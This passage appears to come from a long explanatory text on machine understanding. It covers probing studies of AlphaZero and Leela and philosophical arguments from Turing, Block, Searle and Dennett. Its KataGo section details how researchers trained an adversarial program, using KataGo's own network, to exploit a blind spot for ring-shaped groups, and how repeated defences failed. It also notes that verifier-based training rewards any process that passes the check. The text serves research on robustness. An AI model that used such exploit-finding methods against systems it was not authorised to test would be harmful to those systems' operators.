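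Many concepts passed this test, including Stockfish's overall score for a position, which combines a lot of chess knowledge. The team measured the probe's accuracy by r², which is 0 if the probe does no better than always guessing the average score and 1 if it is always exactly right. Early in training r² was very low, but from 64,000 steps onwards it was above 0.75 after ten layers. A second training run gave similar results.

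Another probe could detect whether the opponent was threatening checkmate on the next move, so AlphaZero's network seems to look at least one move ahead without relying on the search.

The probes' mistakes were informative too. In 12 positions, the probe's prediction was far more favourable to White than Stockfish's score, and in all 12 White could take Black's queen. Stockfish's evaluation can ignore such a capture because its search will follow the exchange to the end. AlphaZero's search may stop halfway through an exchange, so its network needs to take the capture into account. Random noise in the probe would be unlikely to produce this pattern, which fits the difference between the two programs' searches.

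McGrath and colleagues could not recover every concept. The number of pawns on squares of the same colour as a bishop, for example, was hard to read from any layer. They also caution that there is no set value of r² at which a concept counts as present, and that a probe finds only a correlation. The network may therefore contain something that usually goes along with king safety instead of king safety itself.

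Some concepts, including threats, were easiest to read in the early layers and much harder to read in later ones. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar drop in a 270-million-parameter chess network. Human concepts such as control of the centre were readable with up to 85% accuracy in early layers but only 50–65% in deeper ones. The paper describes the deeper layers as drifting towards "alien representations". That is possible, but McGrath and colleagues give a less dramatic explanation for AlphaZero, which may use a concept in an intermediate calculation and then discard it, or store it in a form that a simple probe can't read.

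### Looking ahead in Leela

In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) tested whether a network uses the information that probes detect. They interfered with the network of Leela Chess Zero, a strong chess program similar to AlphaZero. They switched off the program's search, so the network had to choose a move after processing the position once. Without search, it still has a rating of over 2600 on the chess site Lichess.

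In one puzzle, White moves a knight to g6, where a pawn takes it. White's rook then gives checkmate on h4. The knight move looks like a blunder to anyone who hasn't seen the rook move coming. A network could still find the knight move without looking ahead if it had learned that knights often do well in similar-looking positions.

Leela's network keeps separate activations for each of the 64 squares, much as a language model does for each token. Jenner and colleagues could therefore check whether h4, where the rook will land, affects whether Leela chooses the knight move. They kept roughly 22,500 of 900,000 puzzles, those that Leela solved but a weaker version of it failed, since these are the most likely to require looking ahead.

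They first changed a detail of the board that altered Leela's preferred move but made little difference to the weaker network. Then they copied the activation of a single square from the altered board into a run on the original board. At layer 10, copying the square of the follow-up move (h4 in the example) had an average effect equivalent to cutting the probability of the right first move from 50% to 13%. Among the other squares, excluding the altered square and the square of the first move, the one with the largest effect in each puzzle had a much smaller effect, equivalent to a cut from 50% to about 37%.

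They also found a component in layer 12 that often carries information from the square of the follow-up move back to the square of the first move. The component has 4,096 links between pairs of squares. In more than a tenth of the puzzles, cutting only the link from the follow-up move's square to the first move's square had an effect at least as large as a fall from 50% to 18%. Cutting the other 4,095 links together had a much smaller effect.

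Finally, they trained a probe to predict the square of the follow-up move. It was right 92% of the time, compared with 15% for a probe on a network with random parameters.

This is better evidence than probes alone provide, because removing the information changed the move. The similar experiment on tic-tac-toe could show only that the model had selected its move by a late layer. In Leela, the experiments showed that the choice of a move depended partly on a possible later move.

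Jenner and colleagues don't know exactly how Leela looks ahead. They tested whether it follows one line of play, but not whether it compares several. They also chose unusually difficult positions, so Leela may play most ordinary moves without looking ahead. The effects were weaker in puzzles where the opponent's reply landed on a different square from the first move. The selection cut the share of such puzzles from 53% to 17%, so part of what the team found may be specific to sacrifices. This version of Leela also learned by imitating an earlier version's search results, not directly from its own games. It does look ahead, but it may do so using a compressed copy of that search.

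### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

Probes can find concepts in AlphaZero's network that people already have. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023) looked for new ones by comparing the best line of play that AlphaZero's search found in a position with worse lines from the same position. It looked for patterns in the network's activity that were consistently stronger along the best line.

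The team showed people a pattern only if it passed two tests. It had to be teachable, meaning that an earlier, weaker copy of AlphaZero got better at other positions of the same kind after training on positions where the pattern was strong. It also had to be new, meaning that activity from AlphaZero's own games accounted for it better than activity from human games did.

Four leading grandmasters then took part in three phases. They solved puzzles based on the concepts, studied more puzzles with AlphaZero's solutions, and finally solved new puzzles without help. Each saw 36 to 48 puzzles in total. The counts in the table are inferred from the percentages, which fit 12 puzzles per phase for three of the players and 16 for the fourth.

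| Grandmaster | Before seeing AlphaZero's solutions | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 16 (44%) |

All four players improved, and their combined score rose from 13 of 52 puzzles to 24. Although they are among the best players in the world, they got three quarters of the puzzles wrong at first. But the fourth player solved only one more puzzle than before, and Schut and colleagues also describe a case in which a player did not learn the concept. The study describes no comparison group that practised without AlphaZero's solutions, so some of the gain may come from practice, easier puzzles in the last phase, or learning to expect strange moves.

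Schut and colleagues published the study in *PNAS* in April 2025. It gives a different kind of support from the other two, because an accidental pattern in AlphaZero's network would be unlikely to help a person find good moves. Four players are too few to show how much of AlphaZero's advantage over people consists of concepts that people could learn.

### The ring that defeats KataGo

In Go, players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 board. Connected stones of one colour form a group, and the empty points next to the group are its liberties. A player captures a group by filling its last liberty. Most groups branch like a tree, but a cyclic group closes into a ring, usually with some of the opponent's stones inside it. The same rules apply to a ring as to any other group, and people who can count liberties have no special trouble with one.

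KataGo is an open-source Go program that learned from self-play, much as AlphaZero did. In 2022 it was the strongest Go program that anyone could download. For *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained a second program solely to beat it.

1. The attacking program started with random parameters and played against a frozen copy of KataGo. It learned only from its own moves, because copying KataGo's moves would have taught it to play like KataGo.
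2. During its search, the attacker used KataGo's own network to predict KataGo's replies. In ordinary self-play, a program assumes that its opponent plays as it does. The attacker could feed positions to KataGo's network but could not see its parameters.
3. It first faced early, weak versions of KataGo and moved on to a stronger one each time it was winning often enough. Later the team also increased KataGo's search, up to 131,072 simulations per move.

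The first attacker exploited the scoring rules by getting KataGo to pass too soon, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. The team added a fixed rule that stopped KataGo from passing early, then trained a new attacker. That attacker discovered the ring, using about 14% of the computing power it took to train KataGo.

In a typical game that the team analysed, KataGo estimated its chance of winning at over 90% before move 10. From move 20, the attacker built a small group that looked dead, and KataGo gradually surrounded it with a ring of stones. At move 74, the attacker began to surround the ring from outside. KataGo could have saved the ring with a simple move at any time before move 189, and the team's Go expert thought that someone who had played for only a few months might have found that move. KataGo played elsewhere and lost the whole ring. In such games, it typically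 estimates its chance of winning at above 99% until shortly before the capture, often until one move before.

More search helped KataGo, but not enough.

| KataGo's simulations per move | Games won by the attacker | Games played |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 1,000 |
| 4,096 | 97.3% | 1,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 82% | 50 |
| 10,000,000 | 72% | 50 |

With 4,096 simulations, KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players. Ten million simulations take more than an hour per move on an expensive home computer. Wang and colleagues took five positions from lost games, each the last in which KataGo could still have won, and gave it a billion simulations. It chose a losing move in all five, partly because the attacker had learned to set deeper traps. KataGo with more search made its decisive mistake about eight moves before the capture, compared with about six for a version with less search.

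The attacker is a poor Go player. It lost to a novice on the research team, and after more than 2,300 games on a public server its rank was around 17 kyu, a beginner's level. Beginners beat the attacker, the attacker beats KataGo, and KataGo beats professionals, so no single scale of playing strength can rank them all.

The team's Go expert, Kellin Pelrine, learned the method by studying the attacker's games, then used it without help from a computer. He built a small group for the program to surround, encircled the resulting ring, and made the capture certain before the program reacted. He also had to hold enough of the rest of the board for the capture to decide the game. Pelrine won 14 of 15 games against the strongest program then available on the server, a version of KataGo that someone else had set up. He also won after giving it nine free stones at the start, an advantage with which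 a human professional would almost never lose.

Pelrine also beat Leela Zero, a different Go program, at a setting where top professionals normally can't win. The attacking program won only 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against a third program, ELF OpenGo. The attacker used KataGo's network to predict both programs' replies, which must have put it at a disadvantage. But a person could learn the general idea from the attacker's games and apply it more widely than the attacker could.

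### What happens in KataGo's network

Wang and colleagues compared pairs of positions that differed only in one or two stones, which completed the ring in one position and left it broken in the other. They chose pairs in which this difference hardly mattered to the game, so that both positions had the same best move and the same player in the lead. Many versions of KataGo still evaluated the two positions very differently in some pairs.

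The network's activity on the two positions was fairly similar up to layer 25. At layer 26, two or three channels (sets of activations with one number for each point on the board) differed across the whole board. These channels showed nothing unusual in a control pair, where the ring was broken both before and after the change. After KataGo's developers trained it on ring positions, the activity in these channels changed.

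These channels are probably connected with the mistake, but they may not cause it, since the researchers examined only a few positions and other measures showed changes some layers earlier. The comparison also suggests that the network responds to rings in some way, because its activity differs when a ring closes, but this difference doesn't lead to a correct judgment of whether the ring is safe.

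### Attempts at repair

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of its training games from ring positions, and they later raised the share to a few tenths of a percent. This worked against the original attacker, which lost all 50 games to a May 2023 version of KataGo that used only 32 simulations per move. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further, and it won 47% of games against the same version at 4,096 simulations per move, still by capturing rings.

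In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested this defence on later versions of KataGo and tried two other defences. They trained a new attacker against each defended program.

| Defended program | Attacker's wins at 4,096 simulations | Attacker's wins at 65,536 simulations |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | 65% | 27% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 75% | 56% |
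| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence, January 2024 | 59% | 42% |
| New program with a different type of network, January 2024 | – | 78% |

The defended programs faced different attackers, so the table can't show whether KataGo became easier to beat between December and May. It does show that more than a year of practice with rings had not removed its weakness to them. The May 2024 version lost to an attack that used a larger, more oblong ring than the original. The December 2023 version also had a weakness unrelated to rings. One attacker won 91% of games against it, at 512 simulations, by getting it to give away two stones for nothing.

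In each of the nine rounds, KataGo trained against the latest attacker until it stopped improving, and then a new attacker trained against KataGo. Each version of KataGo usually beat the attackers from earlier rounds, but the next attacker would find a ring that differed only in ways a human player would consider minor. The defence did make attacks harder. One new attacker won 81% of games when the final version used 512 simulations but only 4% when it used 4,096.

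KataGo's network passes information between neighbouring points. Its main developer, David Wu, suggested that it might have learned a local method of judging whether a group is safe, which fails on large groups. To test this, Tseng and colleagues took a different type of network, a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly, and trained it from scratch on its own games. With enough search it reached the level of top human players, but it also lost to the ring attack. At 512 simulations, it lost 2.5% of games to the original attacker, which had never trained against it.

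This result makes self-play a more likely cause, although Tseng and colleagues don't rule out that a much deeper transformer would do better. In self-play both sides share the same weakness, so if neither recognizes that a ring is in danger, neither will try to capture it, and the games will contain few examples of the mistake. Setting up the trap also takes dozens of apparently bad moves, which a program trained to beat itself is unlikely to make. Tesauro had described the same risk of self-play in games without dice.

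Tseng and colleagues mention one more attempt from 2024, *ResTNet*, which combines the two types of network. It handled a set of ring positions better than a standard network of similar size, but was still vulnerable. They also see some reason for optimism, because in the arms race, learning to resist a particular attack took only about an eighteenth of the computing power needed to find new attacks. A faster way to generate varied attacks might therefore make a full defence feasible.

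### Real concepts and a missing rule

These studies found evidence of concepts in chess programs and of the blind spot in Go programs, but none found both in the same network. Still, the programs learned in closely related ways, and the two findings are easy to reconcile because training gave the networks whatever helped them in the games they played. That included king safety and looking ahead in chess, and a way to judge whether groups are safe in Go. KataGo's judgment of groups must be very accurate on ordinary shapes, because otherwise it could not beat professionals.

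Amateurs use the rule that connected stones live or die together, whatever shape they make. KataGo's judgments agree with this rule almost everywhere in normal play but depart from it on rings, so KataGo must have learned something narrower than the rule. No number of ordinary games would reveal the difference. Before 2022, someone could reasonably but wrongly have inferred from KataGo's results that it could judge the safety of any group that a beginner could.

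A Go game soon reaches positions that no program has seen before, and KataGo still plays them better than any person, so its mistakes with rings also don't show that it has only memorised positions or relies on superficial tricks. Tseng and colleagues say that leading Go programs "fail to represent" cyclic shapes. This seems slightly too strong, because some of KataGo's activity changes when a ring closes, and the failure is in what the network computes from the shape.

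### Human blind spots

People have blind spots too. Backgammon experts long preferred slotting, for example, and even the best Go players make moves that KataGo would rate as mistakes. If one weakness showed that a player doesn't understand the game, no human would understand Go either.

The comparison is also unfair to KataGo in one respect, because the attacker could play an enormous number of games against an opponent that never learned from its losses. Nobody can practise like this against a human grandmaster, but if someone could, they might find a trick that looked just as absurd. Research on images gives this idea some support. Tseng and colleagues cite work from 2023 which found that subtle changes designed to mislead image-recognition programs also influence human perception.

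They propose a standard that allows for human fallibility. A program is "human-robust" if there is no point at which a person of ordinary skill could take over and, without hindsight, consistently get a much better result. A program can meet this standard and still make mistakes, as long as people would make them too. None of the Go programs they tested met it, because an amateur could avoid these losses almost every time, usually by capturing the stones inside the ring before losing the ring.

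The remaining difference between people and programs is how they correct mistakes. Backgammon experts could learn from an analysis and give up slotting. A Go novice who loses a ring can learn the defence from one sentence and then use it for rings of different shapes and sizes. After 17 months of training that included ring positions, KataGo still lost most of its games to an attacker that used a ring of a new shape.

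## The argument that performance and understanding can come apart

KataGo's results gave no sign of its trouble with rings until researchers trained an opponent to look for weaknesses. Similarly, a pupil's correct answers don't show her teacher that she is dividing fractions by a rule she can't explain, and a language model's correct answer of 1/4 wouldn't show that it had simplified 16/64 by crossing out the sixes. One short argument underlies all three cases, and philosophers were making versions of it decades before RLVR existed.

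### The argument in steps

1. A verifier computes the reward from a model's output, and a benchmark computes its score in the same way.
2. On any finite set of tested cases, different inner processes can give the same outputs.
3. Systems that work quite differently inside can therefore earn the same reward and the same score.
4. So the reward and the score don't fix what the process is.
5. If understanding depends even partly on the process, a high score doesn't settle whether the system understands.

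Philosophers call this underdetermination, because the evidence fits more than one explanation. Scoring the chain of thought as well doesn't avoid the problem, since the model writes that too. Only the last step of the argument is really open to dispute, because someone may hold that understanding is just reliable performance, whatever produces it.

Chen, Grimm and colleagues (2026), in *Machine understanding*, illustrate that disagreement with two imaginary systems that predict how far an object falls in a given time. LOOK-UP stores a table of measurements. EQUATION computes d = ½gt², which ignores air resistance. On one test, LOOK-UP gets 83% of the answers right and EQUATION gets 76%. Two imaginary scientists agree on the test results but rank the systems differently. Dr Benchmark, who thinks understanding consists of performance, ranks LOOK-UP higher. Dr Decode, who treats performance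 only as evidence of understanding, prefers EQUATION because its formula captures how distance depends on time. If the table has no entry for 2.37 seconds, only EQUATION can predict the distance for that time (about 27.5 metres). Dr Benchmark could therefore come to prefer EQUATION after a broader test while still thinking that understanding consists of performance.

The argument shows only a gap in the evidence, not that language models don't understand. A process that involves understanding could have produced the score, and the score can change the odds that it did if the rival processes would have led to different results. Suppose a teacher thinks it equally likely that a girl understands division and that she has only learned the upside-down rule. The girl would get about 19 out of 20 either way, so the mark leaves the odds at 1 to 1. But if pupils who understand answer the question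 about half-litre glasses correctly 90% of the time, and pupils who know only the rule do so 10% of the time, a right answer moves the odds to 9 to 1 in favour of understanding and a wrong one moves them to 9 to 1 against.

How much the gap matters in practice depends on whether training is likely to produce the rival processes, and sometimes it does produce them. *The Debate Over Understanding in AI's Large Language Models* (Mitchell and Krakauer, 2022) describes a test in which a program reads a short argument and chooses which of two statements is consistent with it. BERT, an early language model, scored nearly as well as people. Researchers then found that the mere presence of words such as "not" helped predict the right choice. After they removed these clues from the test, BERT did about as well as random guessing.

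BERT is very old for this field, and today's leading models would not fail in this way. But RLVR adds a reason for caution that didn't apply to BERT. It reinforces any process that passes the check, and benchmarks often use the same kind of check. Chen and colleagues cite Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Testing models on new problems in a changed form helps, because training could not have favoured a process for passing those particular tests.

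### Turing's replacement for the question

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Alan Turing (1950) thought it was a mistake to start from the meaning of "think". If ordinary usage decided the matter, an opinion poll could settle whether machines can think, which he considered absurd. He proposed a game instead. An interrogator puts written questions to a man and a woman and tries to work out which is which. Turing then asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often if a machine took the man's place.

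This is a much harder test than a fixed set of questions, because the interrogator can follow up on any answer. Turing compared it to an oral examination, which tests whether candidates understand something or have learned it "parrot fashion". In his example, the examiner asks a poet why a line says "a summer's day" and whether "a spring day" would do as well. The question about half-litre glasses has the same purpose.

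Turing also answered the objection that a machine could say all the right things and feel nothing. He replied that by that standard nobody can be sure that anyone else thinks, so people politely assume that everyone does.

That reply is right that if outputs alone can't show that a machine understands, they can't show it for a neighbour either. But people also know that a neighbour has the same kind of brain as they do and learned in much the same way. This is why exams work reasonably well on people. Chen and colleagues cite the bar exam, on which GPT-4 scored in the top 10%. A law graduate with a high score usually has relevant knowledge and experience, and few people could pass by rote. Mitchell and Krakauer point out that language models can store correlations on a scale no person could, so the same score may be weaker evidence of understanding in a model.

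### A table large enough to pass

In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block described a machine that would pass Turing's test without thinking. Programmers write down every sensible conversation that could fit into an hour-long test, and the machine stores them all. Each time the interrogator types a line, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with everything typed so far and replies with the next line of that conversation. Its answers would be as good as a person's, but it only looks them up. Block concluded that intelligence depends on how a system produces its behaviour as well as on the behaviour itself.

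Nobody could build this machine. If the interrogator had only 100 sensible things to type at each of 50 turns, the table would need 10¹⁰⁰ entries, far more than there are atoms in the observable universe. Block accepted this but said it didn't matter, because he was attacking a definition of intelligence, and a definition has to hold for imaginary cases too. That seems right, but the example gives much less reason to doubt real systems, because a real system that passed such a test could not be using a table.

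The sizes involved can be calculated for addition. There are 9 billion ten-digit numbers, and so about 8 × 10¹⁹ pairs of them. A table of all their sums would fill about 350 million one-terabyte drives, whereas a model with a trillion parameters, at two bytes each, fits on two. Training could not have supplied the table either. Even if each of the 27 trillion tokens in MiMo-V2-Flash's pretraining text had contained a different sum, the text would have covered only about one pair in three million.

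A model that gets 100 random ten-digit sums right must therefore be calculating in some way. It could not be relying on what the computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati calls approximate retrieval either. *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)* describes this as working out an answer from similar problems in the training text. That might be enough for a familiar type of word problem, but a sum has to be exactly right.

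The 100 correct answers still don't show how the model calculates. School addition works from right to left and carries a 1 whenever a column comes to 10 or more. Suppose a network instead computes the carry into each column from only the five columns to its right. This method fails only when each of those five columns adds up to 9 and a carry comes in from further right, which happens in about one random sum in 45,000. The network would have a 98% chance of getting all 1,000 of 1,000 random sums right, but it would answer 9,999,000,000 instead of 10,000,000,000 for 5,555,555,555 + 4,444,444,445.

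In training on random sums, the reward would almost never distinguish this network from one that adds properly. An examiner who suspected the flaw could find it with one question, but would have to suspect it first. (KataGo's developer suspected a similar short-range method behind its trouble with rings.)

Tables and procedures are also less separate than Block's example suggests. A person adding in columns relies on a memorised table of 100 single-digit sums. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, say that a giant table of stored sums would not make a model competent at addition, because the model couldn't handle new cases, but that a general method would, even if no human adds that way. They also cite studies of small networks trained on modular addition, in which 9 + 5 can be 2, as on a clock face. A network could contain a general method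 and still get answers wrong because memorised answers interfered with it. Some fully trained networks used several methods at once, so a model may not have a single procedure for a task.

### The Chinese Room

Block's machine seems unintelligent because it has the wrong kind of process. John Searle argued in 1980 that even the right program would not be enough for understanding. In his thought experiment, a person who knows no Chinese sits in a room with a book of rules for handling Chinese symbols. People outside pass in questions, and the person follows the rules and passes out fluent answers. Nobody outside can tell that the person understands none of it. Searle concluded that a computer doesn't understand Chinese just by running a program, since the person does everything the computer would do without understanding Chinese.

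This conclusion goes beyond underdetermination. The rule book could contain any program, including one with an accurate model of everything the conversation is about. If Searle is right, researchers could read every step of a model's processing and still have no proof that it understands. He accepted that a machine can understand, since he regarded the brain as one that does. But he claimed that brains understand because of their physical powers, which a program doesn't reproduce.

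The best-known reply is that the person is only part of a larger system, and that the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answered that the person could memorise the book and do all the work mentally, and would still understand no Chinese. But memorising the book would only move the system into the person's head, and the person might not be aware of whatever the system understands.

The example is also persuasive partly because it is easy to picture a process much smaller than the one a large model runs. A model that uses all of its trillion parameters needs about two trillion arithmetic operations for each token. A person doing one operation per second would need more than 60,000 years to produce the first token of an answer. Intuitions about a person with a book are a poor guide to a process of that size. They might still be correct, but the thought experiment doesn't show that they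 are.

A related argument is about where words get their meaning. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2020 thought experiment by the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller. A very clever octopus taps the cable between two islands, learns the patterns in the islanders' messages, and starts to impersonate one of them. It handles small talk well, but when the other islander asks for help against a bear, it has nothing useful to say because it has never encountered the things the words refer to.

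Piantadosi and Hill reply that much of a concept's meaning lies in its relations to other concepts, which text can teach, and that people learn words like "quark" and "prime number" this way. Mandelkern and Linzen reply that models can refer to things through the community whose texts they learn from, just as people can talk about a distant galaxy they have never seen. The octopus's lack of contact with the physical world matters least in mathematics, where RLVR works best, because people have no physical contact with mathematical objects either.

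RLVR on code also gives the model some connection between a word like "loop" and what a loop does, though it still has no such connection for a word like "bear". Van Duijn and colleagues note that an agent gets feedback when it runs a program or deletes a file, but that this feedback changes its parameters only if developers train on such episodes. Training with a verifier that runs the model's code is a simple case of this.

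### Competence without comprehension

The philosopher Daniel Dennett used the phrase "competence without comprehension" for a pattern he saw in both biology and computing. Termites build elaborate, well-ventilated mounds, although no termite has a plan. Natural selection kept the behaviours that worked, and nothing in the process had to represent why. Turing had similarly shown that a machine can do arithmetic perfectly by following simple steps, without understanding what a number is.

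The description fits RLVR well, since neither the check nor the update includes an explanation of why an attempt succeeded. On this view, high competence is unsurprising and gives no special reason to infer comprehension.

People who quote Dennett's phrase "competence without comprehension" against language models often leave out his view of what comprehension is. He thought it came in degrees and consisted of many competences working together, including the ability to test ideas before acting on them. He did not think it was an extra ingredient that turns competence into something else. If he was right, a system could come to comprehend by acquiring more competences, with no exact point at which comprehension began.

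Mitchell and Krakauer raise the same possibility. They ask whether a system whose enormous store of correlations gives it abilities equal to human understanding should still be described as having competence without comprehension, or whether it has a new, nonhuman form of understanding. On the gradual view, though, a yes-or-no answer about any particular model is somewhat arbitrary, and two people who accept that view can still disagree about how much a model comprehends.

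### When failure hides an ability

Failure can also be a poor guide to understanding, as linguists and psychologists have long recognised. Noam Chomsky distinguished competence, a speaker's knowledge of a language, from performance, the speaker's use of it on a particular occasion. (Dennett's "competence" is closer to Chomsky's performance, which often causes confusion.) *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) gives the example of a native speaker who says "I swimmed yesterday". This is only a slip, since the speaker knows the past tense of "swim". An English speaker who can't follow Mandarin, by contrast, doesn't know the language.

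Firestone argues that researchers should apply the same distinction to machines, and uses psychology to show that it can lead to either conclusion. Babies evidently expect unsupported objects to fall, because they stare longer at an object floating without support than at one resting on a surface. They may seem not to know this when they drop their toys, but they drop them because they can't yet control their hands well.

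Chimpanzees can't make the sounds of English, so researchers taught a chimpanzee called Nim Chimpsky sign language. Nim learned some words and short phrases but never the grammar. Because he still failed after the researchers had removed the obvious obstacle, it became more likely that he lacked the ability to learn grammar.

Firestone proposes three ways to make comparisons fairer: give the machine human limits, give people the machine's limits, or choose a different task for each that tests the same thing. One experiment gave people the machine's limits. They looked at patterns that seemed meaningless but that an image-recognition program had given labels such as "crossword puzzle". When people had to pick from a fixed list of labels, as the program did, they chose the program's label more often than chance would predict. Fairer tests can also confirm a difference between people and machines.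 Nine image networks did little better than chance at judging whether two shapes were the same, and neither eyesight nor the choice of labels explained their poor performance.

For language models, Millière and Rathkopf describe three kinds of obstacle:

- **Extra demands in the task.** Asked which is the better sentence, "Every child has studied" or "Every child have studied", a model may choose wrongly even though it gives the correct sentence a higher probability. It has the grammar but has trouble with questions about grammar.
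- **Too little computation.** A reasoning model may fail when it has to answer briefly and succeed on the same problem with a longer chain of thought.
- **Interference inside the network.** The modular-addition networks that knew a general method but were held back by memorised answers are an example.

Some gains from RLVR seem to come from removing obstacles of the first kind. In the short training run that Du and colleagues examined, the model often found the right answer before training but left out the required markers. In Chomsky's terms, training a model to reliably solve a problem it used to solve once in 256 attempts improves its performance, and the dispute over pass@k is about whether it also improves competence. Millière and Rathkopf define competence as a system's computational capacity to meet a standard under ideal conditions, and it's unclear whether 256 attempts and a perfect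 verifier count as ideal conditions or as a different task.

KataGo's trouble with rings looks more like the failure at Nim than the babies' failure. KataGo still lost most of its games to the attacker when it ran ten million simulations per move, so a lack of computation is unlikely to explain the losses.

### Four accounts of understanding

Whether a score shows understanding depends on what understanding is. The table lists four common kinds of view and what good results after RLVR would show under each.

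| Account | What it requires | What RLVR performance shows | What further evidence would count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural | Reliable success over a wide range of cases | Understanding of the kinds of task tested, to the extent that success is reliable | Success in new formats, unusual cases and tests designed to find weaknesses |
| Model-based | An internal model of the subject that produces the answers | Indirect evidence, which is good only if no shortcut could earn the score | Probes, with interventions that change the answers as the internal model predicts |
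| Explanatory | A grasp of why something is so and what would change it | Little when the check covers only the final answer | Explanations that carry over to changed cases and agree with what the model does |
| Conscious | A subjective experience of grasping the meaning | Almost nothing either way | An accepted theory of consciousness that applies to machines |

Chen and colleagues call the **behavioural** account "ability-based" and trace it partly to Ludwig Wittgenstein's idea that the meaning of a word is its use. It fits how developers test models, and it is the account most favourable to RLVR. Its weakness is that an ability covers more cases than anyone can test. The network that looks only five columns ahead has passed every random test it is likely to be given, but a behaviourist who learns of its flaw would have to withdraw the claim that it can add.

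Mitchell and Krakauer describe human understanding as based on concepts, which are mental models that include causes. They compare its growth to the progress from Ptolemy's many circles to Kepler's ellipses and then to Newton's gravity, with each model more compact than the last. Freeborn (2026), in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, proposes a less demanding definition that could apply to machines. Under this definition, a system understands a property of its subject if it has an internal model that tracks real regularities, stable rules connect the model to the subject, and the system can use the model to make reliable predictions. Pure memorisation doesn't qualify because it doesn't shorten the data, whereas a model of a regularity is shorter than a list of its instances.

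The Othello-GPT experiments met much of this standard. A small network learned to predict legal moves in the board game Othello from lists of moves alone. Van Duijn and colleagues describe how probes could recover the whole board from the network's activity, with each square coded as "mine" or "yours". When researchers edited this internal board, the network predicted moves that were legal on the edited board, so it had evidently used the information.

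Good predictions can also come from a bad internal model. Chen and colleagues cite a network that was trained on taxi routes and predicted routes well, although its internal map contained impossible streets. Having a good internal model is not enough for understanding if the system doesn't use it. Few people would say that someone who keeps misapplying Newton's law understands it, even if a scan could somehow find the law in their brain.

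**Explanatory understanding** is understanding why something is true. The philosopher Alison Hills describes it as a group of abilities, including following someone else's explanation, giving one's own, and doing the same for a similar but different case. Stephen Grimm, a philosopher who co-wrote *Machine understanding*, describes understanding as grasping how things depend on one another. The philosopher James Woodward connects this with the ability to answer "what if things had been different?" The girl with the upside-down rule lacks explanatory understanding because she can't say why the rule works, or how the number of glasses would change if each held a third of a litre.

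But an explanation is also an output, so the same argument applies to it. van Duijn and colleagues describe models that correctly defined an ABAB rhyme scheme and then failed to write one, in ways that no person who could define it would. This suggests that a fluent explanation is weaker evidence of understanding from a model than from a person. A better test is to change a condition and check whether the explanation and the answer both change correctly.

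Philosophers disagree about whether understanding requires consciousness. Searle's 1980 paper is mainly about whether symbols mean anything to the system that uses them, but he later tied this closely to consciousness. An example from Chen and colleagues shows the appeal of the idea. Someone can know that the Sun is 1,300,000 times the size of the Earth and still feel that they understand the difference much better after seeing a bowling ball next to a peppercorn. But people often feel that they understand something when they are wrong about it. There is also no accepted way to measure consciousness in a machine, and a mathematics score could not settle whether a machine has it.

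Chen and colleagues also discuss a requirement that can be added to any of these accounts, that the system acquired its abilities through the right kind of contact with the subject. The octopus fails this requirement. They suggest that the choice of account should depend on the purpose. Someone who wants working code may care only about performance, whereas someone who studies intelligence will care about how the system works internally. This is sensible, but the two interests overlap. A person who relies on a program in untested conditions needs to know whether its method will still work there, and that depends on how the program works internally.

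### The dispute among current writers

Mitchell and Krakauer report a 2022 survey that asked 480 language researchers whether a model trained only on text could ever understand language in some non-trivial sense. Fifty-one percent said yes and 49% said no. Mitchell and Krakauer write that many sceptics think people are too ready to see a mind behind fluent text, as users did with Eliza, a very simple chatbot of the 1960s. They also quote a warning that systems trained on language alone are "doomed to a shallow understanding".

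Millière and Rathkopf accept that reading human qualities into machines is a danger, but argue that researchers have overcorrected. They describe two forms of anthropocentric bias, the habit of judging machines by human standards without a good reason. One is assuming that any failure shows a missing ability, and the other is dismissing a success because the machine's method differs from the human one. As an example of an unfair comparison, they cite a test on sentences with several clauses nested inside each other. People did better than language models, but only the people had received instructions and practice. When another researcher put a few examples in the prompt, the models did as well as people or better.

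It is also unfair to compare machines with ideal people. *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* uses the term "anthropofabulation" for scoring machines against an inflated idea of human competence. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) gives the example of demanding near-perfect grammar from a network while overlooking the mistakes people make.

The charge is fair against anyone who infers from one odd mistake that a model understands nothing. It is less effective against the underdetermination argument, which doesn't require a machine to work as people do. The network's method of looking only five columns ahead is flawed because it gives wrong answers, and it would be flawed even if every human added that way. Millière and Rathkopf would agree, since they judge competence by how general and flexible a method is. But a score on random problems can greatly overstate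 how general a method is.

In *Understanding Large Language Models*, Keller and Eisenmann (2026) reply to two other sceptical arguments. The first is that a system trained only to predict the next word can't have developed anything as complex as thought. They answer that evolution selected only for survival and reproduction but still produced animals that defend territory and form friendships. The same reply works for RLVR, whose reward is usually just 1 or 0, because a simple target doesn't determine what a network will develop to reach it. The second argument is that a system either thinks at the human level or doesn't think at all, so any failure on a task people find easy proves that it doesn't think.

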